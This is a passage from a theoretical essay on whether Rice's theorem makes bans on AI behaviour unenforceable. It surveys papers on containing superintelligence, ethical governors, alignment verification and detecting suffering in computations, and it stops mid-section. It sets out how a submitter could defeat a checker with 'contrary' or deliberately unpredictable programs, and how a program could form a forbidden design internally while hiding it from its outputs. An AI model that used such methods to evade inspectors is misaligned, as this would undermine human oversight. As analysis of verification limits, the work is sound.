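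To check the response rule, the gatekeeper could ask the oracle whether the assistant's program answers input 0, then input 1, and so on. A single no would confirm a violation, but as long as the answers were yes, the gatekeeper would have to keep asking. So the oracle would let the gatekeeper confirm violations of the response rule but not compliance, which is what it can already do for safety without an oracle. To decide response, the gatekeeper would need a stronger oracle that could answer halting questions about programs that use the first one.

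Pérez-Acle proves that confidentiality is on the second level too. From any program p, he builds a new program that publishes an endless series of zeros if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it runs p on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and publishes a zero each time p answers. If p answers every input, both secrets produce the same endless series. If p fails to answer some input, the series for secret 1 stops there. The new program therefore keeps the confidentiality rule exactly when p keeps the response rule, so anyone who could decide confidentiality could also decide response.

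Pérez-Acle suggests that the Collatz conjecture could replace Goldbach's in the safety example, but in its usual form it belongs one level higher. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Anyone can check a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture in a finite time, but a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture might be a number whose sequence keeps growing and never returns to 1, and following the sequence would never establish this. A program designed to perform the forbidden operation after finding a counterexample might therefore get stuck on the first one it reached. The conjecture fits the response rule much better, because a program that reads n, follows the sequence and answers on reaching 1 will answer every positive n exactly when the conjecture is true.

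A deadline makes the response rule easier to enforce. If a program must answer each input within a stated number of steps, the gatekeeper can confirm a violation by running the program and seeing that it misses the deadline. If the rule also covers only a fixed, finite list of inputs, the gatekeeper can decide whether the program complies by running it on all of them. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case.

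## The argument from undecidability to unenforceable bans

Several authors have used Rice's theorem, or the halting problem directly, to argue that nobody could reliably enforce rules on advanced AI. Applied to a ban on some behaviour of digital minds, the argument has four premises:

1. The ban concerns what a program does when it runs.
2. Whether a program does the banned thing is a non-trivial, extensional property.
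3. The checker must handle every program that anyone could write in a universal language.
4. The checker must always give an answer, and the answer must never be wrong.

Therefore, no such checker exists.

The conclusion follows from the premises because it is Rice's theorem applied to a mechanical checker. Anyone who wants a checker has to give up a premise. An authority could give up premise 1 by rewriting the ban to cover only what a checker can read in the program's text or in documents submitted with it. Premise 2 fails if suffering, or designing a weapon in thought, is an internal property. The authority could give up premise 3 by admitting only minds with a restricted architecture. Limiting time and memory also gives up premise 3, because the checker then has to handle only programs that stay within the limit. Letting the checker answer "don't know" gives up premise 4.

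Even if all four premises hold, they rule out only a perfect check in advance, which is not enough to show that the ban is unenforceable. Countries enforce laws against fraud even though no procedure recognises every fraudulent contract before anyone signs it. They investigate afterwards and punish offenders, which deters others. This approach would work less well for the weapon rule and the suffering rule, because a violation may leave no trace outside the computer, and punishment does not undo suffering.

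### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known version of the argument. It divides the task of containing a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human, into two functions. Harm takes a program and its input, which may describe the whole state of the world, and determines whether running the program would harm humans. Control lets the program run only if Harm returns "no".

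To show that Harm cannot exist, they use the wrapper from the forbidden-string example, with a harmful act in place of the string. T can be any Turing machine and I any input:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

If Harm existed, it would decide the halting problem. The proof assumes that running T on I cannot itself hurt anyone, because T is isolated from the outside world. That assumption is doubtful if computations can suffer.

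Alfonseca and colleagues have therefore proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will do harm. To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any Turing machine, and that its input may include anything such a machine can run. They assert that a checker would have to simulate the program, although a checker can sometimes learn what it needs from the code, as with Countdown. They also state that Rice's theorem covers any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, without requiring the property to be extensional. Read literally, their version would make it undecidable whether a program's text contains a given word.

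Proponents of this argument acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those for train scheduling, and that approximate checks with a small error rate are possible. But they dismiss restricted programs as useless for superintelligence, which they expect to run on universal languages and take the state of the world as input. People can also write easily verified programs in universal languages, so the choice of language does not by itself rule out verification.

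To show how hard containment would be in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues compare it to the search for busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on a blank tape of any machine that has the same number of states and eventually halts. The five-state record holder ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. They suggest that if such tiny machines are this hard to judge, a superintelligence must be harder. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state machine with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed the record. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, because nobody designed those tiny machines to be understood. As Alfonseca and colleagues note, undecidability still allows a solution for any given number of states, but the methods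 must keep getting more complex as the number grows.

### Robots that never stop

*Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) proves a version of Rice's theorem for robots. The original theorem does not apply to them directly, because a robot never finishes running and has to respond to its surroundings in a limited time. In the paper's model, a robot endlessly repeats a cycle of reading its sensors, computing and acting, and each cycle takes at most a fixed number of instructions. The robot complies with a rule if every stream of inputs and actions it could produce complies.

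Their theorem covers rules they call regular. A rule is regular if idling before a violation never excuses it and if, whenever idling forever breaks the rule, idling forever after any finite period of activity also breaks it. A ban on a particular act is regular, since a robot that only idles never breaks it. A duty to deliver one parcel is not, because idling forever breaks it unless the robot has already delivered the parcel.

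For any regular, non-trivial rule, no procedure can always tell from a robot's program whether the robot complies. To prove this, they have the robot run some program M in the background, a few steps per cycle. What the robot does meanwhile depends on the rule:

- If an idle robot complies, the robot idles until M halts and then acts like a robot that breaks the rule.
- If an idle robot breaks the rule, the robot acts like one that complies until M halts and then idles forever.

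In both cases the robot complies exactly when M never halts, so compliance is not even confirmable. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also say it is easy to see that acting ethically and acting legally are regular, but they do not prove it, and both law and ethics include duties like delivering the parcel.

Their second theorem is about an inspector who reads the robot's program and also tests the robot for a while, choosing its sensor inputs. No such inspector is always right, even one with powers that no computer has. Like the contrary program, the robot in the proof does the opposite of the verdict, but it receives the verdict instead of computing it. The inspector could instead ask whether any verdict, true or false, would lead the robot to break the rule. This robot would break the rule on receiving a "yes", so the inspector could correctly refuse it.

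Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", which are monitors meant to keep a robot from acting unethically by watching its program as it runs and stopping it when necessary. This conclusion is too strong, because a governor that can recognise a forbidden act when the robot attempts it can block the act without predicting what the robot will do later.

### The 2026 papers on AI alignment

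In 2026, several papers applied similar arguments to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* accepts that an exhaustive search could in principle verify one fixed, finite system. Its main new result is about minds that rewrite themselves. If a fixed procedure turns each version of a program into the next, then under certain conditions no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the current and next versions are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof treats this as a property of the current version and applies Rice's theorem to it. For the property to be extensional, meaning that it depends only on a program's outputs, any two programs with the same outputs must still have the same outputs as each other after rewriting. Real minds might not meet this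 condition, since a mind that edits its own code could make different edits to two differently written versions of the same function.

Contrary to the paper's conclusion, a system's future safety can sometimes be certified before the system has stopped changing what it computes. Suppose a program is safe if it halts on every input and never outputs 100, and suppose each rewrite makes a program output one more than before. A program that always outputs 99 becomes unsafe at the next rewrite. A program that always outputs 101 computes something new after every rewrite, yet we can easily prove that it will stay safe forever. The example meets all the theorem's conditions, so we can prove this program safe even though no algorithm can judge every program.

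The paper also argues that having a second AI supervise the first would not solve the problem, because an adequate supervisor would itself be a general, self-modifying AI that needs supervision. But if the first AI has to supply proofs, its supervisor can be a short proof-checking program that never changes.

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, claims that no procedure for certifying alignment can have all three of the following properties:

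- **Soundness:** it certifies only aligned systems.
- **Generality:** it certifies every aligned system, and its certificates cover all possible inputs.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal argues that a check can combine any two of soundness, generality and speed. An exhaustive check is sound and general but slow. A check on a limited range of inputs can be sound and fast but is not general. A score learned from human ratings is fast and applies to every system, but it is not sound because it can approve a misaligned one.

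Agarwal relies on a 2017 proof that checking even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast for every such network would therefore show that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For programs in a universal language, giving up speed is not enough, because no checker is both sound and complete, however slow it is.

Two of Agarwal's arguments also rely on incompatible definitions of alignment. The argument from Rice's theorem requires alignment to be extensional, meaning that it depends only on a system's input-output behavior. Another argument assumes that two systems with identical outputs can differ in alignment because they have different internal goals.

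A later version of the paper tests a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. A fast, sound method could certify a safety property on up to 49% of the region of interest, but was inconclusive on larger parts. This mostly shows the limits of that method, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the theory. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so a computer could check them all almost instantly.

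Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers single cases, each made up of an input, the system's output and the policy that the output must follow. The complexity of a case is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that, for any fixed verifier that proves only true statements, there is a complexity threshold such that the verifier can never prove that a case both follows the policy and exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, a short program could search the verifier's proofs for such a case and print it, which would contradict the case's complexity.

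The theorem shows only that the verifier cannot prove that certain complex cases are complex. Hasan infers that some complex cases must comply without the verifier being able to certify them, but the verifier may still be able to prove that they comply. For example, if the policy is that the output must end in 0, the verifier can check every case by looking at the last digit. Hasan reasonably recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each case, but if the inference were correct, some compliant cases would have no proof that the verifier could accept.

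Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites both Agarwal and Alfonseca et al., but acknowledges that such worst-case results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. Großmann replies that a general guarantee has to cover the worst case, and that even rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times.

### "Every program" and "this program"

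The main objection to all these arguments is that people can still check particular programs, even though no procedure can check every program. It appears in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. We can predict what a program will do if it prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, and researchers have verified much larger programs, including an operating system.

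Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they assumed that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER answers that engineers could build one that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for reasons. CSER accepts that a complex AI may still be very hard to predict in practice.

People have made the same objection on LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI. The post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* asks how one AI could ever tell from another's code how that AI makes decisions. Someone who co-wrote CSER's response replies that the argument "proves too much", since it would imply that nobody can show anything about any program. A comment on another post, *radical intuitionistic rundumschlag*, says the "standard response" is that we only need to judge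 the programs we build.

The objection is logically correct, since undecidability is never a fact about a single program. Any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program must miss some safe ones, but people may still be able to judge those. Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that such a rulebook misses. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rulebook, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. No such certificate can exist, because the rulebook would then have certified an unsafe program. So the program searches forever and is safe. Anyone who trusts the rulebook could accept this argument as proof and add the program to the rulebook, but the new rulebook would miss a different program.

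Focusing on one program helps less if its behaviour depends on its input. The same LessWrong commenter asks how anyone could prove that a single AI is aligned across all possible states of the world. HaltHarm is a single program, yet no procedure can tell for every input whether it will do harm. An authority could easily refuse HaltHarm altogether, since it clearly does harm on some inputs. But if the authority had to approve or reject each input separately, it would again have to judge arbitrary programs. A digital mind that runs any code people send it could pose the same problem.

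### When the inspected party writes the code

CSER's response works best when the people who build a mind want others to be able to verify it. An applicant who wants to design a weapon might instead submit a contrary program, or one that starts work on the weapon only after a search whose outcome nobody can predict. CSER says that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, but this applicant has a reason to make that effort. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper likewise has to judge whatever the AI assistant submits. A mind that rewrites itself creates a similar problem, because the inspector did not choose the later versions.

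This restores only part of premise 3. The checker must now avoid clearing any program that breaks the rule, whoever wrote it, but it does not have to recognise every program that complies. The authority can require a proof of compliance and refuse every program that lacks one. It would refuse contrary programs without working out what they do. An honest applicant whose program was hard to verify could often rewrite it more clearly. The theorem rules out a perfect checker only if the authority also insists on clearing every compliant program, which is part of premise 4.

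The authority can treat self-modification similarly. The procedure a mind uses to rewrite itself is part of its first version's code, so an inspector can require that procedure to accept a change only with a proof that the new version will still obey the rule. The proof must also cover changes to the procedure and any code the mind obtains from elsewhere. The inspector then has to verify the first version and the proof checker, but does not have to predict every later version.

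Engineers have less control over the structure of minds that nobody wrote line by line. They choose how to train a neural network, but training sets its weights, and an emulation copies a brain that evolved. Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying a particular mind of either kind. But engineers can't simply rewrite such a mind more clearly, as a programmer might rewrite an ordinary program, and rewriting an emulated person might produce someone else.

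Refusing such a mind may also do more harm than refusing an ordinary program. Suppose an inspector finds an emulation already running on a private computer, with no proof that it follows the suffering rule. Stopping it could end a life that was going well, but leaving it running could prolong suffering. If the authority must make the right choice for every program it might find, it has accepted premises 3 and 4 in full. It can then escape the argument only by changing the ban or showing that suffering is not an extensional property.

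## Whether the theorem covers suffering inside a computation

Rice's theorem covers suffering only if suffering is extensional, meaning that two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs can't differ in whether they suffer. Some statements of the theorem leave this condition out. Prok (2016), in *Life, The Mind, and Everything*, states the theorem for any non-trivial property of a program, although his proof deals only with whether a program gives a particular output for a particular input. On that wording, suffering would be undecidable as long as some programs suffer and others don't.

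Suppose that some program suffers. Let Ache be a short program that suffers for a moment, outputs nothing and stops. We can add it to the start of Zero, the program that outputs 0 for every input:

```
sore_zero(n):
    run Ache
    output 0
```

This program computes the same function as Zero. If Zero does not suffer, which is hard to doubt, then suffering is an internal property and Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

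The worry about mind crime largely concerns suffering that leaves no trace in a program's outputs. Anyone who adopts the suffering rule for that reason has already accepted that outputs don't settle whether a program contains suffering. This weakens the objection that Ache no longer suffers once it is part of a program that ignores it.

Some views of consciousness tie it to outputs. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes computational functionalism as the thesis that some set of computable input-output mappings is sufficient for consciousness. This is weaker than what Rice's theorem requires. If a certain mapping is sufficient for suffering, every program that computes it suffers, but a program that computes some other mapping might suffer too, as sore_zero does. Suffering would be extensional only if the mapping a program computes always determined whether or not it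 suffers.

### Hertel's assumptions and the views they exclude

Hertel works this out for consciousness in general. In the 2024 version of his paper, he doesn't try to define consciousness precisely. He assumes the following instead:

- Some computations give rise to consciousness and others do not, whatever hardware carries them out.
- Consciousness comes in degrees, but there is a minimum below which it is absent.
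- A simulation of a conscious computation is also conscious.
- Ordinary software, such as word processors and spreadsheets, is not conscious.

A program counts as conscious on an input if it has any experience while running on that input. Hertel extends his main results to detectors for any particular kind of experience, such as pain, so they also apply to detecting suffering.

The first assumption excludes two views on which detecting consciousness is trivial. If everything is conscious, as panpsychists believe, a detector can always output "yes", and if no program is conscious, it can always output "no". Hertel points out that these are the two trivial cases in Rice's theorem.

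If no program is conscious, none suffers, so every program satisfies the suffering rule and the rule is trivial. But if every program is conscious, some might be content, and the rule is trivial only if all of them suffer, in which case it bans all computation.

*Machine Consciousness as Pseudoscience* (2024) argues that no program is conscious. It says that a Turing machine can run any algorithm but cannot run consciousness, which is awareness of mental states and not an algorithm. This doesn't settle much, because opponents claim that running the right algorithm produces consciousness, which doesn't require consciousness to be an algorithm itself. Hertel cites a 2018 summary of interviews with 33 AI researchers, only one of whom believed that machines would never be conscious, but the group was small and not chosen for expertise on consciousness.

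If either view is true, a correct one-line procedure exists, but an authority would have to find out which view is true to know which line to write.

According to integrated information theory, consciousness, and therefore suffering, is a property of physical systems, not of programs. Hertel reports that the theory's supporters compare this to simulating rain, which doesn't wet the floor of the data centre. On this view, running the same program might cause suffering on one machine but not on another, so an inspector would have to examine the hardware as well as the code. Hertel's results concern only detection by computation. He leaves open the possibility that consciousness produces some unknown field or radiation, which an instrument like a Geiger counter could detect.

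### The lemma, and Fox's version for other traits

Hertel's lemma is that, under his assumptions, Rice's theorem does not apply to the property of being capable of consciousness, meaning conscious on at least one input. To prove this, he compares two machines that accept every input and so have the same outputs. The first becomes conscious in the smallest possible number of steps and then accepts, while the second accepts immediately and is never conscious.

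He then shows that we can take any machine that is never conscious and, by adding the minimal conscious machine at the right place, make a version with the same outputs that is conscious on every input, only on the inputs it accepts, or only on those it rejects. No test that looks only at outputs can be reliable, because every unconscious program has a conscious version that would get the same result.

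Fox makes the same point about traits of AI systems in general. He calls a trait "semantic" if all machines that compute the same function share it, and "syntactic" otherwise, so what he calls syntactic includes internal properties. One of his examples is a machine that must not leak classified information. Suppose it writes a classified string on its tape, erases it, and then continues its normal work. Its outputs are the same as before, but anyone watching the tape has seen the secret. Fox accepts that Alfonseca and colleagues are right about containment if harm depends only on outputs, but he rejects that definition of harm and therefore their conclusion.

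He makes a similar argument about morality, using a driverless bus full of schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between a cliff, a cyclist and an oncoming car. A program that makes the right choice an hour later isn't moral, even if it computes the same function as one that makes it in time. This example is less convincing than the tape, because anyone can see when the bus turns. If we count the timing of a robot's actions as part of its output, as Wiedermann and van Leeuwen do in their work on robots, the two programs differ in their output and not just internally.

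Fox acknowledges that none of this makes these traits decidable, and he offers a theorem that can show some syntactic traits are undecidable. A machine with a given trait is an exception if some other machine computes the same function but lacks the trait. The trait is undecidable if it has at least one exception but only finitely many, and some machines with the trait are not exceptions. This is because we could list the exceptions and remove them, which would leave an extensional property that Rice's theorem covers.

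This theorem can't help with suffering, or with any other property that depends only on how a program runs. If sore_zero is an exception, so is every copy of it with a comment added, and because comments can be any length, there are always infinitely many exceptions.

### Why the reduction from halting fails

An internal property can be undecidable even though Rice's theorem doesn't cover it. One example is whether a program ever subtracts. Zero and Countdown differ in this, so the theorem doesn't apply. We can rewrite any program M so that it never subtracts. For example, it can find n − 1 by counting up until it reaches a number k for which k + 1 = n. We then write a wrapper that runs the rewritten M on input w and subtracts once afterwards. The wrapper subtracts exactly when M halts on w, so no procedure can decide whether programs ever subtract.

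We might try the same with suffering:

```
wrapper():
    run M on w
    run Ache
```

If M halts on w, the wrapper suffers. If M never halts, the wrapper never reaches Ache, but it might still suffer, because M might suffer as it runs. So a "yes" from the detector doesn't tell us whether M halts, as Hertel points out for consciousness.

In the subtraction example, we avoided this problem by first removing every subtraction from M. Nobody knows how to remove the consciousness from a program without changing what it computes, or whether this is always possible. Hertel leaves the question open. If it is always possible, every conscious program has a "philosophical zombie", a program with the same outputs and no experience. Otherwise, some functions can be computed only by conscious programs.

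Hertel notes that the reduction would work if we could always remove the consciousness. We would need only one zombie, meaning a program that gives the same results as a universal machine but is never conscious, because we could put it in the wrapper's first line and use it for every M.

### Detectors that cannot be conscious

Since the reduction fails, Hertel turns to a version of the contrary program. Suppose we have an infallible detector that takes a program and an input, always answers, and is never conscious itself. We write:

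```
contrary(p):
    ask the detector whether p is conscious when its input is p
    if the answer is yes, stop
    if the answer is no, run the minimal conscious program
```

We then run this program on its own text. If the detector answers "yes", the program stops, having run only the detector and a few ordinary instructions. None of these is conscious, so the "yes" was wrong. If the detector answers "no", the program becomes conscious, so the "no" was wrong. Therefore any infallible detector of consciousness must itself be capable of consciousness.

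The same proof works for any particular experience. For suffering, we replace the minimal conscious program with Ache and conclude that a detector that can never suffer can't be infallible about suffering.

The proof also shows that an infallible detector of suffering would have to suffer while it examined the contrary program. The detector can't answer "no" about that program, so it must answer "yes", which means the program suffers before it stops. The detector is the only part of the program that could be suffering. An authority that used the detector on this program would therefore break its own rule.

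The proof doesn't support Hertel's suggestion that it "takes one to know one" when it comes to recognising consciousness. It relies on the detector being unconscious only to make the answer "yes" wrong, and doesn't depend on whether consciousness helps the detector do its job. If we added the minimal conscious program to the start of any detector, the proof would no longer apply to it, but it would be no better at detecting consciousness. It would be right about the contrary program only because that program contains a copy of the detector, which is now conscious.

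The theorem does apply to any ordinary software an authority might use today, if we grant Hertel's assumption that such software isn't conscious. It doesn't apply to a check that may leave some programs undecided, such as the "nonperson predicates" Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for clearing some programs that are certainly not people.

### Detectors limited to n steps

Hertel also asks whether a step limit makes consciousness decidable, as it does halting, and proves one positive and one negative result.

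For the positive result, he also has to assume that consciousness obeys some laws of physics, even if we don't know them yet, and that a powerful enough computer could simulate the laws of physics and report which of them were involved. The detector then simulates a physical computer running the program for n steps. It answers "yes" if the laws that govern consciousness are involved at any point.

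This detector always stops and is always right, but that result depends mostly on the second assumption. As Hertel says, building the detector would require solving the problem of what consciousness is and simulating physics far better than anyone can now. By his assumptions, the detector would also be conscious whenever the program it examined was, so using it to check for suffering could cause the suffering.

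Hertel proves that a detector incapable of consciousness cannot always tell whether a program is conscious within n steps if the detector must finish within n − χ − p steps. Here χ is the number of steps that the minimal conscious program takes, and p is the number of steps that the contrary program needs for its own bookkeeping.

The proof uses another contrary program, which runs the detector on its own text and waits until exactly n − χ − p steps have passed. If the answer was "no", it then runs the minimal conscious program, which takes χ steps. If the answer was "yes", it does something unconscious for χ steps. The detector is therefore wrong in both cases. The bookkeeping takes the remaining p steps, so the run lasts exactly n steps. If the detector took more than n − χ − p steps, the contrary program would get its answer too late to become conscious within the first n steps, and there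 would be no contradiction.

Hertel sees signs of an extreme threshold here, since n can be enormous while χ + p stays the same. With n steps, he argues, the problem is solvable, and with slightly fewer it isn't. But his positive result doesn't give a detector that finishes in n steps. Simulating the physics of a whole computer would presumably take far more steps than the computer itself does, and Hertel sets no limit on the time. The two results also differ in whether the detector may be conscious. He acknowledges that it would be better to change one condition at a time, and conjectures what would happen in the cases he couldn't prove:

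| What the detector must do | Detector may be conscious | Detector is incapable of consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a program's whole run | Impossible (conjecture) | Impossible (proved) |
| Judge the first n steps, with no limit on its own time | Possible (proved, given the assumptions about physics) | Impossible (conjecture) |
| Judge the first n steps, in slightly fewer than n steps | Impossible (conjecture) | Impossible (proved) |

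The conjecture in the top row matters most for the suffering rule because, if it is true, no detector can be infallible. Hertel believes it mainly because of the analogy with Rice's theorem.

If every conscious program has an unconscious equivalent (a zombie), then the universal machine has one, so the reduction from halting works and the conjecture in the top row is true. But the detector that simulates physics would also have a zombie, which would give the same correct answers about the first n steps. The conjecture in the middle row would then be false if the assumptions about physics hold. Hertel's conjectures can therefore all be true only if some conscious programs have no zombie or those assumptions fail.

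### A search that might feel nothing

To prove the top conjecture, we only need some family of programs that plainly don't suffer but whose halting is undecidable, so we don't have to remove the consciousness from every program. Searches for solutions to equations may be such a family.

In 1900, as the tenth problem on his list, the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. This remains true if we allow only solutions that are 0 or greater. The proof gives a mechanical way to turn any program M and input w into a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when M halts on w.

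Let q be any polynomial with k unknowns. Consider this program:

```
search():
    for b = 0, 1, 2, and so on without end:
        for every choice of x1, ..., xk between 0 and b:
            if q(x1, ..., xk) = 0, run Ache and stop
```

If the equation q = 0 has a solution, the program eventually finds one and suffers. Otherwise, it does arithmetic forever. Suppose this arithmetic involves no suffering. Then the program suffers exactly when the equation has a solution. An infallible detector of suffering would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem, so no such detector exists.

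This argument requires no assumption about the detector, which may be conscious, suffer, and run for any length of time. If we replace Ache with the minimal conscious program and assume that the search isn't conscious, the same argument proves Hertel's top conjecture.

It also shows that compliance with the suffering rule isn't confirmable. If it were, we could confirm that an equation has no solution by confirming that the search never suffers. Since we can already confirm that an equation has a solution by finding one, Hilbert's tenth problem would then be decidable.

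The argument needs only two premises about suffering: some program suffers, and searching for a solution that doesn't exist involves no suffering. Hertel's assumptions, read literally, seem to support the second premise, at least for consciousness, because he lists spreadsheets as ordinary unconscious software and a spreadsheet could do this kind of arithmetic. But his list also includes operating systems, which run whatever program a user opens, and he says elsewhere that software that emulates a computer could be conscious when it runs the right program. The second premise therefore depends on whether the search is more like a spreadsheet adding up figures or an operating system running a mind.

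A serious argument supports the second answer. When we turn M and w into an equation, a solution can encode M's entire run. In one standard construction, the digits of a few huge numbers record M's state at every step, and the equation holds only if each state follows correctly from the one before. If M is a mind that suffers and then halts, checking the solution means doing arithmetic on a complete record of its suffering, which may amount to running the mind.

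This objection matters only for equations without a solution, because when there is a solution, the program goes on to run Ache and suffers anyway. Suppose that M is a mind that suffers forever. Its equation has no solution, but the search tries every combination of numbers, including ones that record the first million steps of M's run correctly and then go wrong. If testing such a combination is enough to cause suffering, the search suffers even though it never reaches Ache, which is the same problem that defeated the original reduction.

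However, a record can't be enough by itself to cause suffering. A program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually reach a number that encodes any given record, so if producing the record were enough, counting would cause suffering too. Anyone who makes the objection must therefore say that the suffering comes from testing the record.

The test is very different from running the mind. For any given equation, it takes the same number of additions and multiplications whether the record covers ten steps or ten billion, although the numbers get longer. When M runs, each state produces the next, whereas the search loop supplies the whole record at once and the arithmetic only checks whether its parts fit together. The search also treats the correct records in the same way as the far more numerous meaningless combinations.

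On the other hand, multiplying two long numbers involves every digit, and someone who thinks that any process with the right abstract structure is enough for experience might find that structure in the multiplication. Hertel's assumption that simulations are conscious doesn't settle this, because he doesn't say exactly what counts as a simulation. He says that a simulation computes the same function as the original, but if that were enough, consciousness would be extensional and his lemma would be false. A simulation must therefore do something more. The natural candidate is going through the same steps in the same order, which the search doesn't do.

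If some programs suffer and others don't, it therefore seems more likely than not that the search feels nothing. But the argument is only as strong as that premise, which a theory of suffering could overturn.

### Theorems about internal properties

Logicians have also extended Rice's theorem to some internal properties. Asperti (2008), in *The intensional content of Rice's theorem*, defines a complexity clique as a set of programs that contains, for each program in it, every other program that computes the same function with similar complexity. "Similar" usually means that the running times differ by no more than a constant factor on large inputs. He proves, under weak assumptions about complexity, that every decidable clique is trivial. He also proves that every confirmable clique is extensional.

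The second result shows, for example, that no procedure can confirm that programs run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If this property were confirmable, it would have to be extensional. But it is not extensional, because any fast program has a slow equivalent that wastes time before answering. This also limits what Fox gains by making speed part of the definition of a moral machine. Including speed takes the definition outside Rice's theorem, but properties that involve speed can be undecidable too.

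If Ache exists, Asperti's theorem does not cover suffering. The theorem covers a property only if any two programs with the same outputs and similar running times either both have it or both lack it. Ache takes a fixed number of steps, so adding it to the start of a program changes the running time by at most a constant factor. Zero and sore_zero therefore have the same outputs and similar running times, but only sore_zero suffers.

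*A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2021) generalises the theorem further by letting us choose what counts as a program's "meaning". It might be the function the program computes, its running time, or something else about its run. We also choose a rule for when two meanings count as the same. If these choices satisfy certain conditions, no procedure can decide a property that every program with one meaning has and every program with some other meaning lacks. A sound check for such a property that always gives an answer must refuse at least one program of every meaning, including harmless meanings.

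Their main application concerns relations between a program's variables, such as whether 2x − 3y = 1 holds whenever the program reaches a certain line. They show that this is undecidable even for programs that can only set a variable to 0, copy one variable to another, add 1, and test whether two values are equal. A longer version of the paper, *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics* (2022), counts any event during a run that doesn't affect the output as an internal property that matters in practice, and hidden suffering would be such an event.

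Suppose we define a program's meaning as whether it suffers on each input. Rice's theorem would then apply only if a theory of suffering met two conditions.

One condition is that a fair interpreter exists, which is a program that can run any other program without changing its meaning. For suffering, running a mind through the interpreter must feel the same as running it directly, and the interpreter must add no suffering of its own. Hertel's assumptions come close to this. A theory that ties experience to the hardware might fail the condition, because an interpreter can make the hardware work quite differently.

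Baldan and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem that replaces the fair interpreter with two weaker requirements. We must be able to combine two programs into one that runs the first or the second, depending on whether an input equals one fixed number or another, and we must be able to add an input that the program ignores. Neither change should affect the meaning, and a theory of suffering on which either did would be strange.

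The other condition, which is part of both versions, is much harder to meet. Suppose program b computes a number and program a then uses it. There must be a mechanical way to combine them into a single program that has the same meaning as a would have if it were given the number directly. Whatever happens while the combined program computes b's result must therefore not affect its meaning. If b never finishes, the combined program must have the same meaning as one that gives no result at all.

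This is roughly true for running time under suitable assumptions, because b adds only a fixed number of steps when its input is fixed in advance. But it is false for suffering if we combine the programs in the obvious way, because b might suffer while it computes the number. Hertel found the same gap in the reduction from halting.

The condition doesn't require us to run b, though. The combined program could get b's result in any other way, for example by searching for a solution to an equation that encodes it. A theory on which such searches never involve suffering could therefore meet the condition. This requires slightly more than the argument from Hilbert's tenth problem did, because the search must now involve no suffering even when it succeeds, having just checked a complete record of b's run.

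## Whether the theorem covers designing a weapon in thought

Whether Rice's theorem covers the weapon rule depends on how the rule is worded. An authority could ban programs from outputting a weapon design, forming one in thought, or being able to form one. The table compares these bans, assuming the authority has a test, IsWeapon, that always stops and correctly determines whether any given design is for a banned weapon.

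| Ban | Kind of property | Can violations be confirmed? | Can compliance be confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output ban:** the mind must not output a weapon design | Extensional | Yes | No |
| **Thought ban:** the mind must not form a weapon design internally | Internal | Yes, if an inspector can see every step and recognise a design there | No, under the definition tried below |
| **Ability ban:** the mind must not be able to form a weapon design, whatever anyone asks of it | A claim about all inputs; extensional if "form" means "output", internal otherwise | Yes, on the same condition | No, for the same reasons |

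### Three versions of the rule

Consider a program that searches for a useful medicine:

```
search():
    for every possible design d, shortest first:
        if d passes the test, output d and stop
```

The program's test can be any check that always finishes. The first design that passes might be a weapon as well as a medicine. If the search ends, we can apply IsWeapon to the result to learn whether the program broke the output ban. If no design passes, the search runs forever and the program complies, but we can't learn this by watching it run.

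No other method works for every such search either. Suppose the program's test accepts a text only if it is a particular banned design followed by n blank lines, where M halts on w within n steps. Blank lines don't change what a design is for, so the search outputs a banned design if M halts on w and runs forever if it doesn't. Confirming that the search complies would confirm that M never halts on w.

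The thought ban is different, because a program can find a weapon design and keep quiet about it:

```
quiet():
    for every possible design d, shortest first:
        if IsWeapon(d), erase d, output 0 and stop
```

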